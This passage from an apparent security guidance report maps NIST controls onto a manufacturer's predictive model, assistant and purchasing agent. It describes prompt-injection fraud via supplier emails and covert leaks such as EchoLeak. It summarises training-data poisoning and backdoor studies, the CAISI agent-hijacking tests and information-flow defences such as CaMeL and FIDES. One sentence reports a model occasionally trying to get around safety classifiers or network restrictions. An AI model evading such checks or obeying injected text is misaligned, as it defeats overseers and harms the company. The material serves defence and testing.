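NIST's discussion of SI-15 deals with content shown on a display. An assessor who followed it for the purchasing agent might read the agent's messages and never look at its calls to the order system. The manufacturer should therefore write a separate control for proposed actions, based on the test from the section on catalogues.

Suppose a buyer has approved up to €5,000 for this month's pump parts, and the agent proposes ordering 12 pump seals at €38 each.

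1. *Argument schema.* A program checks each field. The supplier and part numbers exist, the quantity is a whole number from 1 to 500, and the delivery address is one of the company's sites. The price matches the supplier's list. There is no free-text field that could carry a message.
2. *Spending and volume limits.* By this calculation the order costs €456, well within the budget. The program counts all of the month's orders together.
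3. *Dry run.* The order system works out the result without placing the order. It turns out that the supplier sells these seals in boxes of ten, so the order would bring 120 seals for €4,560. The factory uses three a month. The program rejects the order and returns the reason to the agent.
4. *Second attempt.* The agent proposes two boxes, or 20 seals for €760. The order passes the first three checks.
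5. *Human approval.* The company requires approval above €500, so a buyer sees the order and accepts it. The approval applies to these exact fields and lapses if any of them changes.
6. *Reversible operation.* The order waits in an outbox until four o'clock, and the buyer can cancel it until then. The company pays after delivery, when somebody has counted the seals.

Only the dry run caught the mistake with the boxes. Each field was correct, and even the true total was within the budget. But a dry run is only as reliable as the system that performs it, and many outside services don't offer one.

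Delays and cancellations work for orders but not for everything the agent does. It can't take back an email, and an email is free text that no schema describes. The manufacturer can have the agent fill in a template for routine replies and write in its own words only in drafts that a person sends.

Some attacks would pass all six steps. For example, a supplier's email might persuade the agent to choose that supplier whenever it and another approved supplier sell the same part at similar prices. Each order would look fine on its own. The company could detect the attack only by comparing each supplier's share of orders over several months, so it has to keep the logs.

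### What approvers overlook

When a check can't decide, the usual solution is to ask a person for approval, but people stop reading the requests if they get too many. Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found in their review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of the overrides were justified because the alert was irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to ignore the relevant ones too. Purchasing differs from medicine, so these percentages don't apply to it, but people who approve purchases probably develop the same habit.

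If the agent places 60 orders a day and one a month is bad, a buyer who checks everything will see well over a thousand good orders for each bad one. At two minutes per order, the checking takes two hours a day.

Anthropic's two-stage design suggests a better arrangement, in which the buyer takes the role of the second-stage classifier. Programs check all 60 orders, and the buyer sees only those that are large, unusual or connected to a flagged email. If 5.5% of orders reached the buyer, the same rate as with the classifiers, the buyer would have three or four a day and could give each one proper attention.

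Approvers also miss attacks that are hidden from them. The EchoLeak email included a request not to mention it, so the employee had no hint that an outsider had influenced the answer, and the leak looked like a broken image. In the 2024 case, the user saw an ordinary link. A buyer who reads the agent's summary of an order is in a similar position, because a hostile email can shape both the summary and the order.

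The approval screen should therefore take its figures from the order system. It should show the total, the quantity in single pieces, what the company usually orders, and which emails the agent read beforehand. The security team can test approval by slipping a few bad orders into the queue each month, blocking them from going out, and recording how many the buyer catches.

If the buyer doesn't respond, the order should lapse. If running out of the part would stop the factory, the fail-safe procedure can name a second person to call.

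### Where to block, where to hold and where to log

The harm from an error varies widely across the three systems. A wrong score leads to a needless inspection or a missed breakdown. A harmful sentence does damage when somebody believes it or passes it on, and the technician may notice the problem before then. A completed payment may be impossible to recover.

Stopping a good output has a cost too, and the company can compare the two. Let p be the probability that a flagged output is really bad, H the harm if it goes through, and F the cost of blocking a good one. A review costs R, and the reviewer misses a share m of the bad outputs. The average cost per flagged output is then:

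- Let it through and log it: p × H
- Block it: (1 − p) × F
- Hold it for review: R + m × p × H

The last line assumes that reviewers never reject a good output and that waiting costs nothing. The figures below are invented, with R = €15 and m = 30%.

| Flagged output | p | H | F | Log | Block | Hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work order after an odd score | 5% | €150 | €20,000 | €7.50 | €19,000 | €17.25 |
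| Answer that may contain confidential text | 10% | €200 | €5 | €20 | €4.50 | €21 |
| Order with an unusual quantity | 5% | €4,000 | €300 | €200 | €285 | €75 |

The manufacturer should let the odd work order through, since a needless inspection costs much less than a missed breakdown. It should block the doubtful answer, because a technician at a broken press can rephrase the question and won't want to wait for a reviewer. It should hold the purchase order for a buyer to review, but if the buyer were tired and missed 95% of the bad orders, holding would cost €205, slightly more than having no review.

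The program can block a few outputs without any calculation. The agent never has a reason to change a supplier's bank details, and the assistant never has a reason to load an outside image, so the program should always block both.

Averages are less reliable against an attacker, who can learn which orders go to the buyer and stay just below the threshold. The spending limits still cap the loss from these orders. The manufacturer can also send the buyer two or three random unflagged orders a week, so that no order is certain to escape review.

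## Provenance tracking: from dataset records to labels that decide actions

Some attacks contain nothing that a filter can detect. An email announcing a supplier's new bank account, for example, can be polite, short and free of hidden instructions. Whether the company should act on it depends on the account number's provenance, which is the record of where the number came from and who has confirmed it.

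SR-04, the catalogue's entry for provenance, requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain the provenance of whichever systems, components and data the organisation chooses to name. The entry isn't part of the moderate baseline and NIST has not yet tailored it, so the manufacturer has to write most of it.

A useful record has five fields. The table fills them in for one item from each of the manufacturer's systems.

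| Field | Repair report (failure model) | Service bulletin (assistant) | Account number (agent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | A contractor's tablet | The supplier's portal | An email from a supplier |
| Time | Filed on 3 March | Imported on 2 April | Received on 14 May |
| Transformation | Free text turned into a fault code | File cut into 14 passages | Number extracted by a language model |
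| Responsible party | The contractor | The documentation manager | The supplier |
| Integrity check | Hash of the original report | Hash of the original file | Hash of the stored email |

Like a model's signature, the hash shows only that the item is unchanged, so a contractor's false report has a valid hash too.

Even with a perfect record of where the account number came from, the company could still pay a fraudster if no software compares that record with the payment before the money leaves. For the failure model, records are usually enough, because people have weeks between retraining runs to read them. The purchasing agent acts within seconds, so a program has to read the record and decide whether to allow the action.

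### Tracing a bad source through the failure model

Suppose an audit in June finds that a contractor paid per repair has been reporting worn bearings in healthy machines since March. The manufacturer freezes the training data before each retraining run and gives it a version number, so it can look up which models were trained on those reports.

| Model version | In use from | Dataset version | Contractor's reports since March |
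| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 February | D-11 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 April | D-12 | 140 |
| 13 | 1 June | D-13 | 340 |

The team can then work through the problem in order:

1. It searches the "responsible party" field and finds the 340 reports.
2. It lists everything that depends on them. This includes models 12 and 13, but also the test set for model 13 and the score threshold that somebody chose with that test set.
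3. It reinstalls model 11 through the normal release process.
4. It builds a new dataset without the 340 reports, retrains, and compares the result with model 13 on machines that other technicians have checked.
5. It reviews the work orders that models 12 and 13 opened or failed to open.

Without these records, the team would have to discard every repair report since March or guess which ones were false. Some of the 340 are probably accurate, but losing them does little harm. If the factory installed a new type of press in April, model 11 wasn't trained on data from it, so after model 11 is restored, those machines need inspections on a fixed schedule until the retrained model is ready. To restore model 11, the team must also have kept the old software libraries and scaling values, since the weights alone won't reproduce the old scores.

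Each feedback report should also record whether the technician opened the machine because of a score (with the model version), a fixed schedule or a breakdown. This matters because technicians mostly open the machines that the failure model scores highly, so the model influences its own training data. If it gives low scores to machines with a certain fault, technicians rarely open them, and the missing reports make those machines look healthy at the next retraining. The manufacturer can also open ten machines a month at random. Faults found in low-scoring machines from this sample are the best evidence that the model is missing something.

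Lineage also affects who may receive the model. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it has changed after exposure to sensitive information, because someone may be able to extract that information by querying the model. A team can follow this advice only if it knows which datasets went into each version.

### Bills of materials for models and documents

The manufacturer can name nearly every source behind the failure model but knows very little about the language model it rents. Kressel and colleagues complain that vendors describe their huge training sets poorly, and that most organisations run acquired models with little or no way of judging the risk.

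An AI bill of materials is meant to fix this. It extends the parts list that many software companies already supply, and it records the model and its version, the base model it was fine-tuned from, the datasets, the libraries and the file hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software parts lists, both have fields for models and datasets. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, the manufacturer could search its lists and learn within minutes whether the email sorter was built on it.

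The list's usefulness depends on what the supplier enters. "Public web data" in the dataset field is too general to be useful, because it is true of most language models. The manufacturer should still ask for the list, record the gaps under residual risk, and concentrate on the text it supplies itself.

The technicians' assistant retrieves text from manuals and bulletins. Each passage in the search index should be stored with the number and version of its source document, and the log should record which passages went into each answer. If a bulletin turns out to contain a false torque value, the team can then delete its 14 passages and call the technicians who received answers based on them, so that they can correct any wrongly tightened bolts.

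### The 250-document study

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, which made large models look safer because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

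The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, a backdoor chosen to be harmless. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

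The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

This is a narrow test. Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models, and that earlier work found more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules, harder to implant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

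The result is bad news for checks that rely on sampling. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model read about 260 million documents. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one of the 250 is about

10,000 × 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 1%

The reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and they would still have to recognise it. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a more careful attacker would avoid it.

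In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a poisoned corpus and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command, survived that training in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was something that occurs naturally in a user's request, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 10.5% for a rare trigger that the attacker has to plant.

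Hu and colleagues got these results with about 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of the corpus, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked with the smallest amount they tested, about 500,000 tokens. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so a customer who tests a model only on normal tasks would see no sign of a problem.

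Anthropic thinks defenders keep an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set. Both points favour controls on who can contribute. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on repair reports. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning too, even when they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so adding honest reports wouldn't dilute the false ones. Limiting how much text any one person or supplier can contribute would help more, and it requires a "source" field that the contributor can't edit.

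### Marking what a model has written

Provenance also matters for outputs. If a technician pastes a wrong answer from the assistant into a repair report, and the company later adds that report to the search index, the assistant may retrieve its own mistake as evidence.

Content credentials are signed statements attached to a file. They name the person or program that made the file and list later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard. A valid credential on a photo of a worn bearing could show which camera took it and that nobody has edited it since, but it couldn't show that the bearing came from the machine in the report. Credentials are also easy to lose, because screenshots don't carry them over and many websites strip them from uploaded files.

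A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying. In one common design for text, a secret key marks about half of the possible next tokens as favoured at each position, and the software nudges the model towards them. Somebody with the key counts the favoured tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates how far the count lies above chance:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. Thirteen of 20 is the same proportion, but a count that high would happen by chance about 13% of the time. An answer such as "Tighten the cap to 45 Nm" is therefore too short to test, and it leaves the model hardly any choice of words. Rewriting or translating a text weakens the watermark, and a model that an attacker runs privately won't add one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote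 the text.

A simpler method works better for the manufacturer. The assistant's own software can save each answer with the label "generated" and a list of its source passages, and the import job can reject anything with that label. This fails when somebody retypes an answer, but it covers the usual case of copying between company programs.

### CaMeL: a plan from the request, and labels on the data

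For an agent, software can attach a label to each value during a task and check the labels before every tool call. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an idea by Simon Willison, who proposed separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

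1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It hasn't read any emails or documents at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value, such as a name or an amount.
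4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

The separation in the first three steps keeps a hostile email from adding an action, because the email never reaches the model that writes the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal comparison of such designs, confirms that an injection cannot add a call. But an attacker can still change the data inside a planned call, which the tags are meant to catch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a policy that can stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address, even if the quarantined model took the address from a poisoned source. The interpreter sets the tags,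 so the attacker can't get a model to change them.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office also used in the filter tests. Switching on CaMeL's security policies halved the share of tasks it completed.

Banking is probably a hard case because many of its tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying an attached bill. A system that doesn't take instructions from files can't do these tasks. In Microsoft's count (part of the FIDES work described below), the next step depends on what the agent reads for 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the tasks in AgentDojo's general office environment. A company can estimate how many tasks it would lose by sorting a week of its own tasks in the same way.

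### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose the manufacturer lets the purchasing agent pay invoices as well as place orders. A buyer asks it to pay the May invoice for pump seals. The supplier's email contains the invoice and a friendly note with a new account number.

The privileged model plans from the buyer's request alone: find the invoice, read the amount and account number, find the matching order, pay. The quarantined model reads the email and returns €760 and the new number. The interpreter now holds these values:

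| Value | Origin | May it go into a payment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's name | The buyer's request | Yes |
| Amount, €760 | The email | Only if it equals the total of the order |
| Order total, €760 | The order system | Yes |
| New account number | The email | No |
| Old account number | The supplier register | Yes |

The policy blocks the payment because the account number came from an email. A finance clerk then calls the supplier on the phone number in the register. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk enters the new account number in the register, and from then on it has a trusted origin and a named person behind it. The agent can then retry the payment, and the policy will allow it.

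The policy's main advantage over a filter is that it doesn't need to distinguish honest emails from fraudulent ones, because the outcome is the same for both. It works even if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. A message from that mailbox passes every check on its sender, but the policy still applies because the message is an email.

CaMeLoT has a stricter rule that refuses any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. Here, it would refuse every payment whose amount the agent read from an invoice. The manufacturer could satisfy this rule with a better plan that takes the amount from the order and the account from the register, and uses the email only to learn that an invoice has arrived.

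The rule belongs under AC-04, the catalogue's entry for information flow. The manufacturer can file the supplier register, which records who confirmed each change, under SR-04.

### FIDES and the systems of 2026

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same kind of labels, but its planning model works step by step and may see trusted results as they arrive. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels, one for whether outsiders could have influenced it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter labels of both. If purchasing and legal may read a price list, and legal and management may read a contract, only legal may read a summary of the two:

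{purchasing, legal} ∩ {legal, management} = {legal}

FIDES hides a value from the planning model only if seeing it would lower the trust level of the whole conversation. The planning model can still pass the hidden value on by name, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their attack figures exclude cases they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

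| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies, and FIDES completed 50% with them. For a company that runs an unprotected agent today, this comparison will matter more than the one Costa and colleagues stress, in which FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. A stronger model helped (o1 raised the travel result from 41% to 68%), and current models would probably recover more of the loss, but they can't recover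 tasks that the policy blocks on purpose.

The zeros in the table also depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know which fields an attacker will choose, so it has to label each field by who can write to it. If the manufacturer wrongly marked the "remarks" column of a price list as trusted, the policies would treat any text an attacker put there as trusted.

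Newer systems try to reduce overhead or cover cases that earlier ones miss. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool, so it can enforce rules about order, such as "confirm the account before paying". If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation so the model can repair the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents.

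Garby and colleagues examined the labels themselves and found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when that secret causes a program to skip a step. They also found that an attacker could use repeated refusals to learn a secret one bit at a time. They built an agent, Randori, on software with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. On the banking tasks, Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policies turned off.

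Unlike FIDES, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't rely on tool descriptions being trustworthy. It tracks the origin of each argument in a call separately. It derives the agent's permissions from the user's authenticated request, so text that a model generates can't widen them. In 79 comparisons with other defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate 62 times and tied for the lowest 14 times, and it reduced the task completion rate by at most three percentage points.

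Two details make the PACE results less certain. First, the formal guarantee applies to a strict version of PACE, but the tests used a version that can allow some calls the strict one would block. Second, an adaptive attacker failed in all 30 attempts to make the agent exceed its authority, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%.

When Li and colleagues switched off parts of PACE, they found that comparing each call's effects with the user's request provided most of the protection, while tracing paths through the data added less. The manufacturer can apply this finding without adopting any of these systems, because the spending limits and single-task tokens from the section on access control already make a similar comparison.

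### Poisoned memory

The labels in these systems last for one task, but an agent's notes can last for months. If the agent saved the fraudster's account number in a note, it would find what looks like its own record the next time a buyer requested a payment. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a false memory can cause an action without providing any evidence to justify it.

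The program that saves the note should therefore save the label too, along with the email's number, the date and the task. PACE applies the stricter rule from the section on access control and treats everything from memory as untrusted. That is safer, but it would stop the agent from relying on a delivery preference that a buyer entered last week.

Summaries are a particular problem because many agents condense old notes to save space, and if one of 50 notes came from a hostile email, the whole summary has to count as untrusted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same logic to secrecy, so a summary of two records may go out only if the recipient has permission for both. The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by keeping notes from buyers and notes from emails in separate stores and never summarising across them.

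Labels let the team clean up a poisoned memory the way it cleaned up the contractor's reports. The team finds and deletes the notes that came from the email and everything derived from them, then reviews the orders that used any of this material. Restoring last week's copy of the memory would also work, but it would discard a week of good notes.

### A log of who instructed what

After an incident, the company needs to know who asked for an action and what the agent had read before it acted. For the bank account, the log might contain these entries:

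| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 09:02 | Buyer 12 asks for payment of the May invoice for pump seals (request 481) |
| 09:02 | Privileged model, version 3, returns a plan for request 481 |
| 09:03 | Interpreter reads email 7713 |
| 09:03 | Quarantined model returns an amount and an account number from email 7713 |
| 09:03 | Interpreter proposes a payment of €760 to the account from email 7713 |
| 09:03 | Policy 6 refuses: account number not from the supplier register |
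| 09:40 | Finance clerk 4 calls the supplier, who has not changed its account |

Every entry after the first can be traced back to request 481, and refused actions appear as well as completed ones. PACE likewise adds proposals, refusals and cancellations to an append-only record, so somebody can check a decision later without rerunning the agent.

A log shows what the agent read before acting, but not always what made it act. If the agent read 30 emails and then placed an odd order, the team could look for the cause by repeating the task in a test environment with a different email removed each time. As with other tests of agents, the team would need to run each version several times.

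The log also has to resist tampering. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash h also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If somebody deletes or edits an entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so every hour the manufacturer should copy the newest hash to a separate system where the agent and its administrators have no write access. The log will contain prices and emails, so it needs the same read restrictions as they do.

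### Objections and the designers' replies

The most practical objection is that somebody has to write the policies. CaMeL needs rules for the tools it protects, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three general policies, and CaMeLoT uses a language model to turn plain-language requirements into formal rules and ordinary code to reject malformed ones. Neither approach can detect an unwise rule. If a manager allowed account numbers from invoices, the fraudulent payment would pass every check. For an agent with a handful of tools, a person can write and review the rules in an afternoon.

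People also object that labels spread until almost nothing is allowed. The FIDES results support this objection, since policies cut an ordinary agent's completed Slack tasks from 93% to 20%. Designers mainly respond by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model, so that one email doesn't taint the whole task. Costa and colleagues also suggest letting restricted answers through. For example, an isolated model may read an email and answer only "yes" or "no" to "Is this an invoice?", and a single such answer is too short to carry an injected instruction.

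Small answers add up, however. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits of information, so 34 yes-or-no answers can convey it. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer can't tell a harmless exception of this kind from a leak. Their system requires programmers to mark each exception explicitly, so an auditor can at least find them all. The manufacturer could log every exception and limit how many each task may use.

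Finally, labels don't stop harm done by the model's text alone. Costa and colleagues concede that an email can make the isolated model return an empty or false summary. No tool call looks wrong, but the user is misinformed. They suggest stricter policies where this matters, but a policy that refused all untrusted content would make it impossible to summarise such emails.

This limits what labels can do for the technicians' assistant, which only produces text. A false torque value from a supplier's bulletin would reach the technician with all its labels intact. The assistant can at least show the bulletin's number, date and supplier beside the value, so that a technician who doubts it knows whom to call.

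## A complete mapping worked through and tested

The manufacturer can now write its controls into one matrix. The table gives the main controls for each layer, and the full version has more rows, such as those for backups, the email sorter and the query budget. NIST expects companies with several kinds of AI to use its overlays together, each with its own set of controls. The matrix does much the same by giving each system its own row. MFR-01 is the manufacturer's number for a control it had to write itself.

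| Layer and control | System | Threat | Form of the control | Owner | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data, SR-04 | Failure model | False repair reports | Source and dataset version for each report | Head of data engineering | Trace one contractor's reports to every model trained on them |
| Data, SR-04 | Assistant | False page in a supplier document | Document number and version for each passage | Documentation manager | Withdraw a test bulletin, then search for its passages |
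| Data, SR-04 | Agent | False account number or saved note | Supplier register, and a source label on each note | Head of finance | Plant a note from an email and see whether the agent relies on it |
| Model, SI-07 | Failure model | Altered model file | Signature check at loading | Head of data engineering | Change one byte in a copy |
| Model, CM-02 | Assistant | Unannounced change of model or prompt | Fixed model version, stored prompt | Documentation manager | Run the same questions every week |
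| Model, CM-02 | Agent | Changed prompt, tool or limit | The same, plus a list of tools and limits | Head of purchasing | Add an unlisted tool and try to release |
| Access, AC-06 | Failure model | Intruder in the prediction service | Separate account for each program | Identity administrator | Try every forbidden action |
| Access, AC-06 | Assistant | Confidential text in an answer | Search only what this technician may read | Identity administrator | Plant a legal document and ask about it |
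| Access, AC-06 | Agent | Misuse of a buyer's authority | Token for one task, supplier and sum | Identity administrator | Propose an order above the task's limit |
| Access, AC-04 | Failure model | Untrusted text steers an action | Empty: the model reads only numbers | Head of data engineering | Confirm that the input has no text field |
| Access, AC-04 | Assistant | Untrusted text steers an action | Empty: the assistant has no tools that act | Documentation manager | Compare the list of tools before each release |
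| Access, AC-04 | Agent | Untrusted text steers an action | Policy that checks where each value came from | Head of finance | Send an invoice with a new account number |
| Use, SI-10 | Failure model | Falsified reading | Range checks and a second sensor | Head of maintenance | Lower one sensor's reading on a worn bearing |
| Use, SI-10 | Assistant | Instructions in a document | Import rules and a filter | Documentation manager | Adaptive attacks, and false alarms on real manuals |
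| Use, SI-10 | Agent | Instructions in an email | Fixed fields where possible, a filter for the rest | Head of purchasing | Adaptive attacks, and false alarms on real emails |
| Use, SI-15 | Failure model | Missing or implausible scores | Alarms, and inspections if scores stop | Head of maintenance | Disconnect one machine |
| Use, SI-15 | Assistant | Leak through an image, invented torque value | No outside images, torque values checked against passages | Documentation manager | Make the model return both |
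| Use, MFR-01 | Agent | Harmful order within its permissions | Schema, limits, dry run and approval | Head of purchasing | Propose ten times the usual quantity |

AC-06 takes three forms because "least privilege" restricts a different thing in each system. For the failure model, it restricts which files a program may change; for the assistant, which documents a search may return; and for the agent, how much money it may spend on one task. Each form needs its own evidence. For example, a log showing that the training job failed to install a model doesn't show whether a technician can read a lawyer's letter through the assistant.

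SI-10 is strong for the failure model but weak for the agent, for the reasons given in the section on input validation. The manufacturer should therefore judge the agent mainly by its rows under AC-06, AC-04 and MFR-01.

Both empty cells are under AC-04, and each has an owner and a test that checks whether the reason for leaving it empty still holds. The reason for the failure model is unlikely to change, since nobody plans to give it text, but the reason for the assistant holds only until somebody adds a tool.

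An empty cell is harder to interpret when no reason is given. Kressel and colleagues list six platform controls for indirect prompt injection in their threat table, but none for the environment, the model or the data. Yet their interview questions cover how a company scans its data for such injections, so a team that used only the table would miss that control.

### From an assessor's question to evidence

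Those interview questions are the longest part of SAFE-AI. They are organized by control number and by the framework's four system elements, so an assessor can ask about least privilege for the servers and again for the training data. Each question has an expected answer with blanks for the details.

Some of the questions are good. Under AC-06, the assessor asks whether any role has more access than it needs, and how the company assigns permissions to a new plugin. Under AU-02, the assessor asks how the audit trail would help reconstruct an incident.

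The expected answers are often too easy to give. One question asks how the company keeps attackers from bypassing its prompt filters, and the expected answer is that it regularly reviews and updates them using a method the owner fills in. An owner could truthfully say this about a filter that has never stopped an attack. The expected answer on poisoned data under SI-04 is better because it describes a test. The company compares the model's results with a human-checked test set, works out how serious each deviation is and where it came from, and alerts the security office.

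Kressel and colleagues wrote the questions for interviews, so an assessor should ask for a demonstration after each answer. The table shows demonstrations an assessor could request at the manufacturer.

| Element and control | Question, in short | Answer on paper | Evidence that the control works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment, AC-06 | What may each plugin do? | A list of permissions | A log in which the agent's account tried to add a supplier and failed |
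| Platform, SI-10 | How do you keep the filter effective? | "We review it every quarter" | Detection and false-alarm rates from the last adaptive test |
| Platform, AU-02 | Could you reconstruct an incident? | A list of logged events | A colleague reconstructs a staged incident from the logs alone |
| Model, SI-07 | What happens if the model file changes? | A response plan | The server refused an altered copy, and the alert reached the person on duty |
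| Data, SI-04 | How do you find poisoned data? | The name of a product | The share of planted false reports that the product found |

Testing only refusals can mislead, because a broken order system that refused everything would pass. The team should pair every forbidden action with a similar permitted one, such as an order for €610 with one for €590 when the task's limit is €600. Someone other than the control's owner should choose the pairs.

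### Measures for predicting, generating and acting

Overall accuracy hides most of the damage an attack does to the failure model. Suppose the team tests 10,000 weekly predictions, 100 of them for weeks when the machine broke down, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the healthy cases. It catches 85 breakdowns on unaltered readings but only 60 when an attacker lowers one sensor's readings, yet overall accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 98.6%.

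- Overall accuracy falls from 98.9% to 98.6%.
- The share of breakdowns caught falls from 85% to 60%.

The team should report the second figure, together with how far the attacker could change a reading. A result for changes of up to 1 mm/s doesn't apply to an attacker who can lower a reading by 3.5 mm/s.

The team needs to measure the attack success rate and the false-refusal rate on the same version of the assistant, at the same settings, because improving one often makes the other worse. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. If technicians ask the assistant 500 questions a day, a false-refusal rate of 4% leaves 20 of them unanswered, and some technicians will go back to guessing.

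The agent needs a measure of useful work beside a count of unauthorised actions. The figures here are invented.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, hostile email present | Runs with an unauthorised action, hostile email present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No task limits | 94% | 78% | 21% |
| Task limits | 91% | 88% | 2% |
| Task limits, and all flagged emails blocked | 62% | 60% | 1% |

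The last version has the fewest unauthorised actions, but buyers would have to do about a third of the work themselves. The manufacturer would probably choose the middle version and require approval for the orders that worry it most.

The team should also count unauthorised actions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, an agent that produced 2,000 responses a day would do it about once every five days. The reported figure includes only the attempts that monitoring caught.

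### The 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute at NIST published an early government test of indirect prompt injection, which it called agent hijacking. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that summer, according to MeriTalk.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, the benchmark from the filter tests, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the task hidden in the text it read. They spent several days fixing faults in the benchmark and adding more serious hidden tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address.

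The model resisted the published attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and chat environments, although the testers hadn't designed them for those environments.

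A company that relied on the old attacks would have recorded 11% in its matrix and thought the agent fairly safe. The model and the 81% figure are long out of date, but the method is still worth copying.

CAISI also repeated its attacks. With one attempt, the average success rate over five hidden tasks was 57%. With 25 attempts it was 80%.

The average also combines tasks of very different severity. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, and the manufacturer could do the same by reporting "sent a price list" and "placed an order" on separate lines.

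### Where agents stood in 2026

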